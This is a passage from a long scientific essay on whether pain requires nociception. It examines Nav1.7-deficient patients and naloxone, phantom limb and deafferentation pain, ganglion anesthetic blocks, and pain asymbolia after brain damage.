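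In one test, a laser delivered ten pulses of heat to the forearm, each lasting nine thousandths of a second. The laser excites nerve endings in the skin without touching it. After each pulse, participants said whether they had detected anything. The woman detected none of the pulses before the infusions or on saline, but on naloxone she detected 80 percent, almost as many as the healthy participants.

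In another test, a laser held a patch of the forearm at 42, 45 or 48 °C for 25 seconds while the participants continuously rated the heat from 0 (no sensation) to 100 (the worst pain imaginable). Naloxone greatly raised the woman's ratings but left the healthy participants' ratings unchanged.

Her reports are less clear-cut than the dramatic reversal of analgesia that Minett and colleagues describe. Someone can detect a pulse of heat without finding it painful, and nobody asked her whether the pulses hurt. The rating scale covers both mild warmth and agony without marking where pain begins, so a higher rating means only that the heat felt stronger.

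The most direct sign of pain came outside both tests, when she mentioned a general pain in one leg, which she had fractured several times. The experimenters had been heating her arm, so their questions are unlikely to have prompted her to mention leg pain. But this was one remark by one person, and the researchers say they would like to test more people.

The woman still had no Nav1.7 after receiving naloxone, but once the drug blocked her opioids, her other sodium channels could apparently carry enough of the signal for her to feel the heat. Her results suggest that Cox and colleagues went too far in calling the channel "an essential and non-redundant requirement for nociception in humans".

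### Where the signal fails

*Expression of Nav1.7 in DRG neurons extends from peripheral terminals* reports finding Nav1.7 along the whole length of the nociceptor, from the nerve endings in the skin to the terminals in the dorsal horn. Losing Nav1.7 could therefore prevent an impulse from starting, or prevent the nociceptor from passing the impulse on once it reaches the spinal cord.

MacDonald, Sikandar and colleagues (2021) argue in *A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans* that the pain signal is lost in the spinal cord. They studied two strains of mice that had no Nav1.7 in their sensory nerve cells. A fluorescent protein made the cells light up when active, and they watched the dorsal root ganglia of anesthetized mice through a microscope while pinching a hind paw or running ice water or 55 °C water over it.

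Many nociceptors still responded in the two strains of mice without Nav1.7. Heat excited 48 and 34 percent of the active cells in these strains, compared with 45 percent in normal mice. Pinching excited 22 and 27 percent, compared with 40 percent in normal mice. When the researchers heated, cooled or prodded the paw, electrodes in the ganglia recorded about as many impulses as in normal mice. Yet awake mice of the same strains were slow to pull their paws away from heat.

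The researchers then measured glutamate release at the first synapse. They cut slices of spinal cord with the dorsal roots attached, stimulated the roots electrically and used another fluorescent protein to detect glutamate. Triggering any release took an average of 279 microamps in slices from normal mice and 891 in slices from mice without Nav1.7. In another set of slices lacking Nav1.7, naloxone lowered the current needed from 690 microamps to 302, which is close to normal.

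Injecting naloxone around the spinal cord of the mice reversed 76 percent of their insensitivity to heat. A version of the drug that cannot enter the brain or spinal cord had no effect. So most of the impulses in these mice seem to reach the cord, where opioids keep the nociceptors from releasing enough glutamate.

This would also explain why people without Nav1.7 can still feel touch. Nerve cells for light touch normally have the channel too, but they don't appear to have opioid receptors, so extra enkephalin would not silence them. People without Nav1.7 also can't smell, because the nerve endings that carry smell signals have no other sodium channel to use instead. Opioids don't cause this loss, since naloxone did not restore the signals in mice.

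MacDonald and colleagues also gave naloxone to two men without working Nav1.7 and had them rate 25 seconds of heat on the forearm. One man's ratings rose strongly, while the other rated the heat at zero throughout. Counting the woman from 2015, naloxone has raised sensitivity to heat in two of the three people tested. Like her, the men rated how intense the heat felt, so the result is evidence of a stronger sensation and only indirect evidence of pain.

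### The case for failing fibers

McDermott, Weir and colleagues (2019), in *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception*, looked for working nociceptors in three patients and found hardly any sign of them. They put a fine electrode into a nerve in the lower leg and stimulated the skin electrically. C fibers conduct signals more slowly when they fire repeatedly, and different kinds slow down in different patterns, so the researchers could tell from the recordings which kinds were present.

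The researchers recorded 38 working C fibers in the patients. Ten responded to temperature, five responded to light touch, and 23 were outgoing fibers of the sympathetic system. None was a nociceptor, the kind that detects harmful stimuli, whereas about 60 percent of the C fibers found this way in healthy people are nociceptors.

Nociceptors might have been present but too hard to excite, or missing. Skin samples suggest that at least their endings were missing. In the thigh, two patients had no nerve fibers in the outer layer of skin, and the third had almost none. This is consistent with the normal nerve samples of Cox and colleagues, which came from the trunk of a nerve, because the trunk can look healthy after the fibers have died back from the skin.

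McDermott and colleagues also grew nociceptors from the patients' stem cells. These needed about 149 picoamps of current to fire, compared with 102 for cells from healthy people. Repairing one copy of the gene in one patient's cells lowered this to a normal 97. Naloxone made no difference to cells without Nav1.7, which shows that they are hard to excite even without opioids. But the cells in the dish made no detectable enkephalin for naloxone to block, so the experiment can't show that opioids are unimportant in a living patient.

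Some of the patients' nociceptors apparently still worked. Histamine and mustard oil normally make the surrounding skin flush, because impulses spread through the branches of C fibers, which release chemicals that widen blood vessels. All three patients flushed. A local anesthetic prevented the flush from histamine, so nerves must have caused it. The patients felt neither pain nor itch, while ten healthy volunteers all said the mustard oil stung and burned.

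The researchers also scanned the brain of one of the three patients while heating skin they had treated with capsaicin. He rated both pain and unpleasantness at zero, and blood flow increased in fewer areas of his brain than in those of healthy volunteers. However, Salomons and colleagues had earlier found no such difference using painful pressure.

MacDonald and colleagues reply that C fibers are not the only nociceptors. McDermott's group did find A-delta fibers in the patients, and some of these fibers might carry a pain signal. MacDonald and colleagues also cite a child who felt no pain but had normal nerve endings in the skin, and they ask why touch fibers survive without Nav1.7 if losing it makes fibers die back.

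The two groups of patients probably overlap. MacDonald and colleagues say earlier papers described both of their men, and McDermott's is one of the papers they cite. The man who responded to naloxone may therefore be one of the patients in whom McDermott's group found no C-fiber nociceptors. If so, A-delta fibers could have carried the signal that naloxone let through.

Results conflict even in animals. Mckenzie and colleagues report an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which mice without Nav1.7 had trouble starting impulses in their C fibers, an effect that did not involve opioids. *Painful and painless mutations of SCN9A and SCN11A voltage-gated sodium channels* notes that rats without Nav1.7 showed none of the opioid changes. Mice may also be a poor guide to people, because mice without the channel keep the nerve endings in their skin.

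Some proponents of the opioid explanation have found evidence that opioids are not the only cause. In *Analgesia linked to Nav1.7 loss of function requires µ- and δ-opioid receptors* (2018), Pereira, Millet and colleagues studied mice with a different genetic change that made the enkephalin gene as active as it is in mice without Nav1.7. The mice with this change reacted normally to heat and pressure. Pereira and colleagues conclude that insensitivity to pain requires several changes at once, including more responsive opioid receptors, weaker impulses and less transmitter.

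Mckenzie and colleagues decline to name a main cause, because the balance of causes depends on the species, when the animal lost the gene and where researchers record, and may differ between patients. That seems right, since a person could have lost most of their C-fiber nociceptors and also have opioids suppressing whatever the remaining fibers send. The route from skin to brain must have been at least partly intact in the two people who responded to naloxone, because naloxone doesn't grow new fibers.

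### Tingling that warns of harm

The man whose ratings stayed at zero can still tell when something is harming him. Ramirez, Habib and colleagues had already reported his case in *Null mutation in SCN9A in which noxious stimuli can be detected* (2014). As a teenager he began to notice that damaging heat and pressure made him tingle, and he used the tingling to avoid injury. MacDonald and colleagues add that in tests above 42 °C, the tingling grew stronger as the temperature rose, but he never found it unpleasant.

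He then rated 45 to 48 °C at zero in the naloxone experiment, which is odd because he should have felt tingling. He might have thought the scale was only for heat or pain and left the tingling out. If so, his zeros are weaker evidence about naloxone than they seem.

Like pain in other people, the tingling comes from harmful stimuli, varies with their strength, and gets him to protect himself. But it isn't pain, because it doesn't feel bad. It also differs from the pain that patients say they no longer mind after a cingulotomy, because he has never felt pain.

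His case is good evidence that a person can detect harm and act on it without pain. It is weak evidence about which part of the brain makes pain unpleasant, because his brain may not be receiving a normal pain signal. The tingling might come from fibers that never produce unpleasantness in anyone, such as those for touch.

### Judging the pain of others

People with congenital insensitivity to pain grow up among people who wince, cry and complain. How much they learn about pain from this affects how to interpret their reports of their own sensations. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues described painful situations to patients and asked how much each would hurt. The patients' ratings matched those of healthy people, and the patients were about as likely as others to infer pain from a facial expression.

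The patients did worse with video clips of people getting hurt in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted. They rated the pain lower than healthy people did, their ratings varied more from person to person, and the clips upset them less. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings, a link that the researchers did not find in the healthy group. It seems that most people can draw on their own experience when they see a hand caught in a door, whereas these patients have to work out what the other person must be feeling.

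*The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a later study in which Danziger and colleagues scanned 13 patients and 13 healthy volunteers while they watched injuries and pained faces. Two areas that researchers associate with pain, the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, became active in both groups. A popular theory is that this happens because people simulate another person's pain using the circuits for their own, but the patients had never felt pain. Danziger's team suggests that the activity reflects how upsetting the scene is, which would fit evidence that grief and social exclusion activate the same areas.

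However, more activity in these two areas went with more physical arousal only in the healthy volunteers. They may have been simulating the injury after all, as well as finding it upsetting.

The patients understood the word "pain" well enough to judge descriptions of injuries the way other people do. If one of them later feels something new and calls it pain, we have some reason to believe them.

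### Feeling pain for the first time

This has happened at least once without naloxone. *Case Report: Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman who lacks Nav1.7. Doctors recognized her condition when she was seven, at the same time as her older sister's. As a child she burned herself, broke bones and injured her eyes and tongue, all without pain. After giving birth, she developed symptoms that she readily calls pain and that had features of neuropathic pain.

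Her case supports Weisman and colleagues' complaint about the name "congenital insensitivity to pain", because she has the condition and is in pain. It also suggests, more strongly than the naloxone results do, that in at least some people a brain with no history of pain can produce it once a suitable signal arrives. Pain would then differ from reading, which takes years of practice to learn.

The evidence is limited to one woman who calls her symptoms pain, another who mentioned that her leg hurt, and a man who gave higher ratings to heat. All three lacked the Nav1.7 channel, but their nociceptors may still have sent weak signals throughout their lives. Those signals might have been enough to shape the developing brain without being felt as pain. People with the NTRK1 form would provide a stricter test because many of their nociceptors are missing from the start, but naloxone cannot release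 signals from missing cells.

Naloxone given through a vein also reaches the brain. In the mouse experiments it acted in the spinal cord, but nobody has shown that it acted there in the people who responded. It might have changed how their brains handled the signal as well as how much of the signal reached the brain.

MacDonald and colleagues cite one case that could suggest the brain itself is unable to produce pain. Doctors electrically stimulated the dorsal roots of a person with congenital insensitivity, bypassing the skin and most of the nerve, but the person felt no pain. The fault may instead lie at the first synapse, which the impulses would still have had to cross. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to start the signal beyond that synapse, in the spinal cord or the brain.

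## Pain that persists after the nerves are cut

Most people who lose an arm or a leg go on to feel pain in the missing limb. Other people have pain in a cheek that cannot feel a pinprick, in an arm whose nerve roots have torn away from the spinal cord, or in the legs below a complete spinal cord injury. All of these people feel pain in a place where nothing is injuring them, the reverse of the numb hand on the stove.

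Researchers disagree about where this pain starts. Some think the brain or spinal cord generates it after the normal input stops (the central account). Others think the damaged nerve cells keep sending signals, so the input never stopped (the peripheral account). Both accounts would mean that a person can feel pain in a missing limb, but only the central account would mean that they can feel it without any signal from the nerves that used to serve the limb.

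### Phantom limb pain

Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues (2020), in *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain in people with amputations*, pooled earlier surveys and estimated that 64 percent of amputees have phantom limb pain. Among later studies, *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain* found it in 72 percent of South African amputees surveyed by telephone, and *Pain After Lower Limb Amputations* found it in 58 percent of 360 people on a register in Heidelberg. The Heidelberg rate ranged from 43 percent after the loss of part of a foot to 85 percent after amputation through the knee.

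Even more amputees have painless sensations of the missing limb, 95 to 100 percent according to *Phantom limbs and the concept of a neuromatrix*, by the psychologist Ronald Melzack (1990). At first the phantom feels the normal size, and people may try to step onto the floor with it. Over time it may shrink until only a hand or foot remains, at the tip of the stump. People can still feel details of the lost limb, such as a painful bunion or a tight ring.

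Vaso, Adahan and colleagues (2014), in *Peripheral nervous system origin of phantom limb pain*, describe a 57-year-old man from Kosovo who had lost his right foot to a land mine eleven years earlier. He felt his toes coming out of the end of the stump. The big toe felt tightly bound, and he rated the pain at 5 to 6 out of 10. The other four toes did not hurt, and he could spread them away from the big toe at will. His stump contained two neuromas, tangled lumps that form where a cut nerve starts to regrow. When the doctors pressed on one, he flinched and felt something like an electric shock in the phantom toes.

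### Pain in a numb face

A person with anesthesia dolorosa feels pain in a region that has become numb to touch and pinprick. In the face, it is mostly a complication of operations that deliberately damage the trigeminal nerve to stop attacks of facial pain. Elahi and Ho (2014), in *Anesthesia Dolorosa of Trigeminal Nerve, a Rare Complication of Acoustic Neuroma Surgery*, give rates of 0 to 4 percent, depending on the technique.

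One of their two patients was a 63-year-old man who had needed three operations to remove a benign tumor from the nerve for hearing and balance, which runs close to the trigeminal nerve. He could not feel light touch or a pinprick on his right cheek and jaw, yet he had constant, sharp pain there, which he usually rated at 10 out of 10. He said it was as if someone "threw a bolt of lightning at his face." After six months of drugs, biofeedback and self-hypnosis, he rated the pain at 5 and considered that a success.

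The other patient, a 37-year-old woman, had lost all feeling on the right side of her face. Neither trigeminal nerve blocks nor destroying part of the nerve with radio-frequency heat relieved her pain. Elahi and Ho think the pain was central. The failed treatments fit that view, but the pain could also have come from nerve cells that the needle did not reach.

### Pain from torn roots and damaged cords

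A heavy fall on the shoulder, often from a motorcycle, can stretch the nerves of the arm hard enough to tear their roots out of the spinal cord. Doctors call this brachial plexus avulsion, after the network of nerves between the neck and the armpit. Chalil, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dorsal Root Entry Zone Lesioning for Brachial Plexus Avulsion Injuries*, report that up to 90 percent of people with the injury have deafferentation pain. *Usefulness of screening tools in the evaluation of long-term effectiveness of DREZ lesioning* gives lower figures, with early pain in up to 70 percent and severe, intractable pain in up to 20 percent, but these seem to cover all plexus injuries, including those that leave the roots attached. The pain typically begins several days after the accident.

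*Brachial plexus avulsion neuropathic refractory pain* describes a 52-year-old man who had been in a car accident 30 years earlier. His left arm was completely paralyzed and badly wasted, but he had shock-like and burning pain in it, which he rated between 7 and 9. Electrical tests showed complete damage at two of the five levels that supply the arm and partial damage at the other three, so some signals from his arm may still have been reaching the spinal cord.

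About half of people with spinal cord injuries develop neuropathic pain. *Long-term outcome and predictors of neurological recovery in cervical spinal cord injury* cites a pooled estimate of 53 percent and found 47 percent in its own patients. Much of this pain is near the level of the injury, where it could come from damaged nerve roots. Pain well below the injury is harder to explain. It affected 36 of 182 people (about 20 percent) in *Vitamin D deficiency and neuropathic pain in chronic spinal cord injury*. Falci, Morse and colleagues (2024) give a figure of about 27 percent in *Neuropathic pain relief and altered brain networks after dorsal root entry zone microcoagulation*.

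The pain can accompany a detailed phantom limb. Scientific American's *Phantom Limbs* reports that some paraplegics feel their legs cycling constantly, to the point of painful fatigue, while their real legs lie still.

### A severed nerve and a deafferented cord

The spinal cord can still receive signals after a nerve is cut. Devor (2018), in *Rethinking the causes of pain in herpes zoster and postherpetic neuralgia*, distinguishes cutting a nerve from cutting off input to the cord. An amputation cuts the outer branch of a sensory nerve cell, on the skin side of the dorsal root ganglion, but many of the cells survive for decades, still connected to the cord. Pressing on the Kosovan man's stump could not have sent a shock through his phantom toes without such surviving cells.

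Deafferentation requires a break between the ganglion and the spinal cord. When a surgeon cuts a dorsal root, or an accident tears it out, the inner branch dies and the cord loses its input from that root. Lopez and Sdrulla (2021), in *Success with dorsal root entry zone lesioning after a failed trial of spinal cord stimulation*, write that plexus injuries between the ganglion and the cord cause more severe pain than injuries farther out.

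| Cause of the pain | What is broken | Can the sensory nerve cells still send signals to the brain? |
|---|---|---|
| Amputation | The outer branches of the nerve cells | Yes |
| Surgical cutting of dorsal roots | The inner branches | Not through the cut roots |
| Brachial plexus avulsion | The inner branches, often with damage to the cord itself | Not through the torn roots |
| Complete spinal cord injury | The tracts that climb the cord | They can reach the cord below the injury, but should not get past it |

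Phantom limb pain is therefore the most common example of pain without a current injury, but it is a poor test of whether pain can occur without input. The other conditions in the table are better tests.

### Melzack's case for the brain

*Phantom body pain in paraplegics* (Melzack and Loeser, 1978) describes patients who still had severe pain in the legs and lower body after surgeons had removed segments of their spinal cords. The surgery left no route through the cord from the legs to the brain. According to Melzack, the pain continued even after doctors had blocked the sympathetic nerves on both sides. These nerves run in chains beside the spine and might otherwise have carried signals around the gap.

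These cases are good evidence that pain in the legs does not need signals from the legs, but they do not show that it starts in the brain. Cells in the spinal cord just above a break become overactive when they lose their input, as Melzack accepts. He argues that a jumble of activity from such cells could not by itself produce an experience as organized as cramp in one muscle or the ache of a bunion from years before. That is a reason to think the brain organizes the pain, but the brain might also start it or might work on a signal that begins in the cord.

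Melzack proposed that a network spread across much of the brain, which he called the neuromatrix, produces the feeling of having a body. Genes determine its initial connections, and experience adjusts them. Signals circulate through loops between the thalamus and the cortex and through areas involved in emotion. The network gives these signals a characteristic pattern, which Melzack called a neurosignature. Input from the body normally modifies this pattern. When the input stops, the network produces an abnormal pattern, which the person feels as burning. The network may also send increasingly strong signals to move the missing muscles, which Melzack suggested the person feels as cramps or shooting pains.

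The best support for an inborn network comes from children born without a limb who feel one anyway. One six-year-old born without a leg reported a phantom made up of an upper calf and two toes. Melzack argues that a child who was only imagining a normal leg would not have described such a strange one. However, these children report feeling a limb, but not pain in it.

He also cites patients who had an arm numbed with anesthetic at the brachial plexus. About 95 percent report a vivid phantom arm, usually at the side or over the chest. With their eyes closed, they feel it there wherever the real arm is. The anesthetic blocks the arm's signals, so the brain must be able to produce the feeling of an arm without them, at least for a few hours. Again, this is evidence about feeling a limb rather than about pain.

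The neuromatrix theory is hard to test because almost any result fits it. When surgeons removed the somatosensory cortex to treat phantom pain, the pain returned, and Melzack's explanation is that the network is too widespread to remove. He suggested numbing parts of it instead, and in rats, lidocaine in the hypothalamus or in the cingulum, a bundle of fibers beneath the cingulate cortex, reduced pain from experimental stimuli. But any theory in which these areas contribute to pain would predict the same result.

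### Nerve cells that fire without a stimulus

Healthy nerve fibers start impulses at their endings, and pressing on the middle of a nerve does not normally produce a feeling in the skin it serves. After an injury, impulses can also start at the cut end, along damaged stretches of the fiber or in the cell body. Devor calls these places ectopic pacemaker sites. *K+ Channels in Primary Afferents and Their Role in Nerve Injury-Induced Pain* describes recordings in which cells of the dorsal root ganglion became more excitable after nerve injury and sometimes fired without a stimulus. When researchers severed a nerve completely, excitability increased most in the animals that mutilated the affected limb, a behavior that may be a sign of pain.

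Devor developed his ectopic pacemaker hypothesis to explain the pain of shingles. Shingles occurs when the chickenpox virus, dormant since childhood, reactivates in a single ganglion. It causes a painful rash in the skin that the ganglion serves, and in some patients the pain lasts long after the rash has cleared. The traditional explanation is that the virus destroys the ganglion, depriving the spinal cord of its sensory input. Devor objects that neighboring ganglia serve overlapping patches of skin, so losing one ganglion does not make the skin numb. He also objects that surgically cutting a single nerve root almost never causes anesthesia dolorosa.

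He proposes instead that infected nerve cells survive, their fibers shrink back from the skin, and both the shrunken ends and the cell bodies fire by themselves. This fits the finding that patients with more fiber loss in the skin tend to have more pain, as long as the cells are still alive.

The firing cells need not be nociceptors. In shingles, a light touch can hurt, and the pain comes too quickly for the slow C fibers to have carried it. Blocking the fast touch fibers stops this kind of pain. Devor attributes it to central sensitization, in which a barrage of abnormal input makes cells in the spinal cord so responsive that touch signals also hurt. On this view, touch fibers firing by themselves may also cause some of the spontaneous pain.

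### Anesthetizing the ganglion

If cells in the ganglion drive phantom pain, numbing the ganglion should stop it, but numbing the stump should not. Vaso, Devor and colleagues tested this in 31 leg amputees in Albania and Israel.

Researchers injected lidocaine into the fluid around the nerve roots at the base of the spine in 11 of the Albanian patients. All 11 lost their phantom pain, usually within five to ten minutes, and it usually began to return two to three hours later. In 13 patients, including eight of the same people, the researchers used a scanner to guide the injection into the gap between two vertebrae where a single ganglion lies. The phantom pain disappeared in 11 of the 13 and fell by an estimated 60 and 90 percent in the other two. These injections were at least 12 centimetres below the part of the spinal cord that serves the legs, so the drug was unlikely to have acted on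 the cord.

The doctors first told the Kosovan man that an injection was coming and gave none, and then injected salt water without telling him. Neither had any effect. When they secretly injected lidocaine near one ganglion, he volunteered within two minutes that the tightness in his big toe had gone except along one edge. He could still feel the four painless toes until the doctors injected the next ganglion up about half an hour later.

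Another patient had lost both legs. An injection on the right stopped the pain only in his right phantom leg, and an injection on the left a week later stopped it only in the left. Lidocaine circulating in the blood would have affected both sides. Expectation is harder to rule out, since he could presumably tell which side was injected, but sham and salt-water injections almost never changed what patients felt.

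To find out whether the signals started in the ganglion or in the stump, the Israeli doctors used weaker lidocaine. Stopping an impulse that is already traveling along a fiber takes a far higher concentration than stopping a cell from starting impulses. With a solution of about 0.3 percent, the stump did not go numb and the patients could walk on their artificial legs moments later, so signals from the stump were still getting through. Yet 10 of the 15 patients lost their phantom pain completely, and four more reported a drop of at least 75 percent. In two patients in Albania, a spinal or ganglion block relieved phantom pain, but full-strength blocks farther out along the nerve had no effect on it.

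The staff knew what they were injecting, and no group received only placebo. The evidence for the ganglion rather than the stump as the source of the pain comes mostly from the Israeli patients, who had no sham injections and whose syringes also contained a steroid. Even so, the relief was fast and consistent enough to be strong evidence that most of these patients needed the peripheral signal to feel phantom pain.

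### What the blocks leave unexplained

In IASP's *Phantom limb pain*, the psychologist Martin Diers replies that abnormal firing also continues in amputees who have no phantom pain. Such firing is therefore not enough to cause the pain, and neither is losing the normal input, since every amputee loses it and only some are in pain. Diers thinks central and peripheral causes may work together, and he compares phantom pain to tinnitus, which one theory explains as the nervous system filling in sound at frequencies a person can no longer hear.

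Vaso and colleagues' results are compatible with an explanation that combines input from the body with activity in the brain. Melzack accepted that input from the body can trigger or modulate the brain's patterns, but he thought it wasn't essential. The blocks are evidence against this for most of the amputees tested, but the brain could still account for the phantom's shape and position. Vaso and colleagues think that changes in the brain may explain why phantoms shrink into the stump.

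Anesthetics do not always relieve phantom pain. *Reaffirming the link between chronic phantom limb pain and maintained missing hand representation* notes that local blocks have failed in some patients, perhaps because they did not silence every C fiber or did not reach the ganglion. *Development of Phantom Limb Pain after Femoral Nerve Block* (Siddiqui, Sifonios and colleagues, 2014) describes a 29-year-old amputee who developed phantom pain after an anesthetist numbed his femoral nerve. The block apparently caused the pain, which is the opposite of what we would expect if phantom pain simply came from the peripheral nerves. In the rare cases where spinal anesthetics revive old phantom pain, Vaso and colleagues suggest that the injection may have irritated the nerve cells through pressure, cold or chemistry. Similar irritation might explain the amputee's pain after the femoral block.

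The results also conflict on painless phantoms. Melzack reports that most people given a spinal anesthetic feel phantom legs, but in Vaso and colleagues' study the anesthetic removed existing phantoms in 10 of 11 patients. The people Melzack describes had real legs and had felt them minutes before, so their brains may have retained a recent impression of them. Nobody has tested that explanation in these patients.

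### The brain's map of a missing hand

For years, the leading central explanation of phantom pain involved the body map in the somatosensory cortex. According to The Transmitter, when a monkey loses input from a finger, input from nearby fingers or the face takes over that finger's part of the map. Researchers found apparent signs of similar changes in human amputees, and people with more change had more phantom pain. Many concluded that these changes caused the pain.

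The human studies generally compared amputees with other people because the researchers had no scans from before the amputation. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025) compared scans of three adults before they lost an arm with scans taken up to five years afterward. The participants moved their fingers in the scanner before surgery and their phantom fingers afterward. They also moved their lips, because the lip area lies next to the hand area and was expected to expand into it. Scientific American's *The Brain's Map of the Body Is Surprisingly Stable* reports that the hand map still became active in the same way after five years and that the lip area had not expanded into it.

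The study included only three people, but it compared each person's brain before and after surgery, so the result is a serious problem for the claim that large-scale remapping causes phantom pain. It is less of a problem for Melzack's theory, because the inborn network he proposed might be expected to survive the loss of a limb. The result also fits the peripheral account, because signals from the cut nerves could help maintain the brain's map of the limb. *Reaffirming the link* reports that amputees with worse phantom pain show stronger activity in the missing hand's area when they move the phantom. More input from damaged nerves could produce both the pain and the activity, but the correlation does not establish whether one causes the other.

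### Facial pain that faded as neurons died

In *Trigeminal isolated sensory neuropathy (TISN) and FOSMN syndrome*, Cruccu, Pennisi and colleagues (2014) followed 13 patients, for about ten years on average, whose faces were going numb because neurons in the trigeminal ganglion were degenerating. They report that the pain tended to disappear as the numbness increased. They conclude that this argues against the pain being caused by second-order cells, which receive signals from nociceptors, becoming overactive as they lose their input. If that were the cause, the pain should grow worse as more sensory neurons die.

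In the patients Cruccu and colleagues studied, the pain that clearly faded was the kind that came in sudden shocks. The case summaries include at least two patients whose pain began as shocks and who later developed constant pain along with the numbness. Nerve samples and electrical tests also showed that the disease spared the C fibers completely, so the second-order cells had lost only part of their input. Cruccu and colleagues suggest that an imbalance between the surviving C fibers and the dying myelinated fibers might cause the pain. These cases are evidence against the simple idea that losing more input causes more pain, but they do not show what happens when all of the input is gone.

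### Whether a complete cord injury is complete

Doctors diagnose a spinal cord injury as complete based on what the patient can feel and do, so some fibers may still cross the damage. Falci and colleagues cite evidence that stimulating the toes still produces a response in the cortex in up to half of people with clinically complete injuries. Their leg pain might depend on signals that reach the brain without producing any normal feeling. This explanation does not apply to Melzack and Loeser's patients, because surgeons had removed the tissue that such fibers would cross.

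Falci and colleagues operated on eight people with clinically complete spinal cord injuries and severe pain in areas where they could feel nothing. Six rated their worst daily pain at 10, which meant near-suicidal pain. The surgeons put an electrode into the region where the dorsal roots enter the cord, which contains the first synapse of the pain pathway, and found abnormally active cells both above and below the injury. They destroyed these cells with heat. Twelve days later, all eight people had almost complete relief.

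Two patients had refused surgery above the injury for fear of losing their remaining sensation or strength, and their pain returned within two months. Five of the other six still had complete or nearly complete relief after a year, and the sixth had about 50% relief. This suggests that cells above the injury helped cause the pain, but one of the two relapses coincided with a new narrowing of the spinal canal, and the study had no sham operation.

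Falci's group had earlier treated people whose cords were completely severed at the injury. Destroying overactive cells only below the break gave them excellent relief, which is surprising if signals from there cannot reach the brain. The group proposes that the signals bypass the break through the sympathetic nerves. Melzack and Loeser's patients still had pain when doctors blocked those nerves, so this route cannot explain every case unless the blocks were incomplete. Overactive cells above the break could explain the pain that the blocks did not relieve, and signals from below could explain the pain that Falci's group relieved. In either case, the pain could come from the cord rather than from the brain alone.

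### How much of the route can be missing

On both accounts, a person can feel pain in a body part without having the limb, its skin or its nerve endings, and with nothing harmful happening there. On the peripheral account, phantom pain still requires firing cells in the ganglion, and a spinal cord and brain to receive their signals. It therefore depends on much of the same pathway as nociception, although it is not nociception itself.

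It is unclear whether someone can feel pain without any input from the nerves of the painful part, because the relevant cases are disputed. One is brachial plexus avulsion, in which nerve roots serving the arm are torn from the spinal cord. This can injure the cord directly, and *Neuropathic pain after brachial plexus avulsion* concludes that the pain has both central and peripheral causes. *Cervical selective nerve root injection alleviates chronic refractory pain after brachial plexus avulsion* describes a patient whose surgeons had seen that all five roots were torn, yet an injection beside a nerve root eased the pain. A few fibers may have survived, or the drug may have spread to the cord.

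Cleaner evidence comes from an operation that surgeons have largely given up. For several decades they treated severe pain by cutting several neighboring dorsal roots, which numbed the area and usually stopped the pain at once. The old pain must therefore have depended on signals arriving through those roots. But some patients later developed a new, constant pain in the numb area. The spinal cord had lost its input from that area but had not been directly injured. Even Devor, a leading defender of the peripheral account, therefore accepts that deafferentation by itself can cause pain, presumably from cells inside the central nervous system.

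These patients could feel pain without working nerves from the painful area, but other nerves still connected the rest of the body to the brain, so none of these cases shows whether a brain with no input from any part of the body could produce pain.

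## Brain damage and the parts of the brain that pain needs

People with phantom limb pain have lost a limb, but their brains are intact. Strokes, infections and surgery can destroy parts of the brain itself. If someone stops feeling pain after losing one of these parts, feeling pain may depend on that part.

Pain normally combines a sensation with unpleasantness, so neurologists have looked for patients who have one without the other. One kind of patient would feel a burning in the thumb and not mind it. The other would feel something unpleasant but be unable to say where it was or what it was like. Finding both kinds would demonstrate a double dissociation.

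### Pain asymbolia

In 1928 the Austrian psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with brain damage who barely reacted when they pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects. She never pulled her arm back forcefully or tried to avoid the examiner. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, she could still tell sharp stimuli from dull ones all over her body. Schilder and Stengel called the condition pain asymbolia. Doctors have reported only about 30 cases.

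These patients ignore other dangers too. In *When Pain Isn't Painful* (The Philosophers' Magazine), the philosopher David Bain describes patients who put their hands in flames and did not flinch when doctors came at them with hammers, knives and needles. One man recognized a truck's horn but did not get out of the way, and the truck nearly ran him over.

The most careful study is *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988). It describes six stroke patients who were alert and cooperative and could perceive pain, but responded to it with little or no movement or emotion, wherever on the body it was applied. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) describes the tests. The doctors applied painful heat, pricked and pinched the patients, squeezed their calves and Achilles tendons, and pretended to slap or punch them or to stick needles in their eyes. The patients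 hardly flinched. Some laughed, and none got angry. Five of the six also ignored spoken threats.

Six patients were indifferent to pain after brain damage that included the insula in every case. The damage was on the left side of the brain in four patients and on the right in two. A stroke on one side of the brain usually dulls feeling on the opposite side of the body, but these patients were indifferent to pain on both sides, so losing part of a sensory map probably doesn't explain their indifference.

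Berthier and colleagues also gave three of the patients electric shocks of increasing strength. The patients first called the shocks painful at an average of 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap between the first painful shock and the strongest tolerated one was over 600 percent larger in the patients than in the healthy people.

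With only three patients, a real difference in the threshold could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The doctors had selected patients who could perceive pain, so the study can't show how often the sensation survives this kind of damage. The patients did eventually find the shocks intolerable, which may only mean that the shocks felt very intense, but could also mean that a strong enough shock was still unpleasant. The philosopher Thomas Park similarly holds that asymbolia greatly reduces the unpleasantness of pain but doesn't eliminate it.

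### Lobotomy, cingulotomy and morphine

Operations and drugs have also left people saying that they are in pain but not bothered by it. Surgeons once used lobotomy, which cuts connections to the front of the brain, as a last resort for chronic pain. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, writes that these patients said the pain was as strong as before and felt the same, but no longer troubled them. Yet their automatic reactions to harmful stimuli were intact and often exaggerated.

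Bain suggests that lobotomy takes away worry about pain but leaves its unpleasantness. Someone with constant back pain suffers from the ache and from wondering what is causing it and whether it will become unbearable. A person who had lost only the worry would still pull away from a pin, as lobotomy patients do. Patients with asymbolia do not pull away, so they seem to have lost something more basic than worry.

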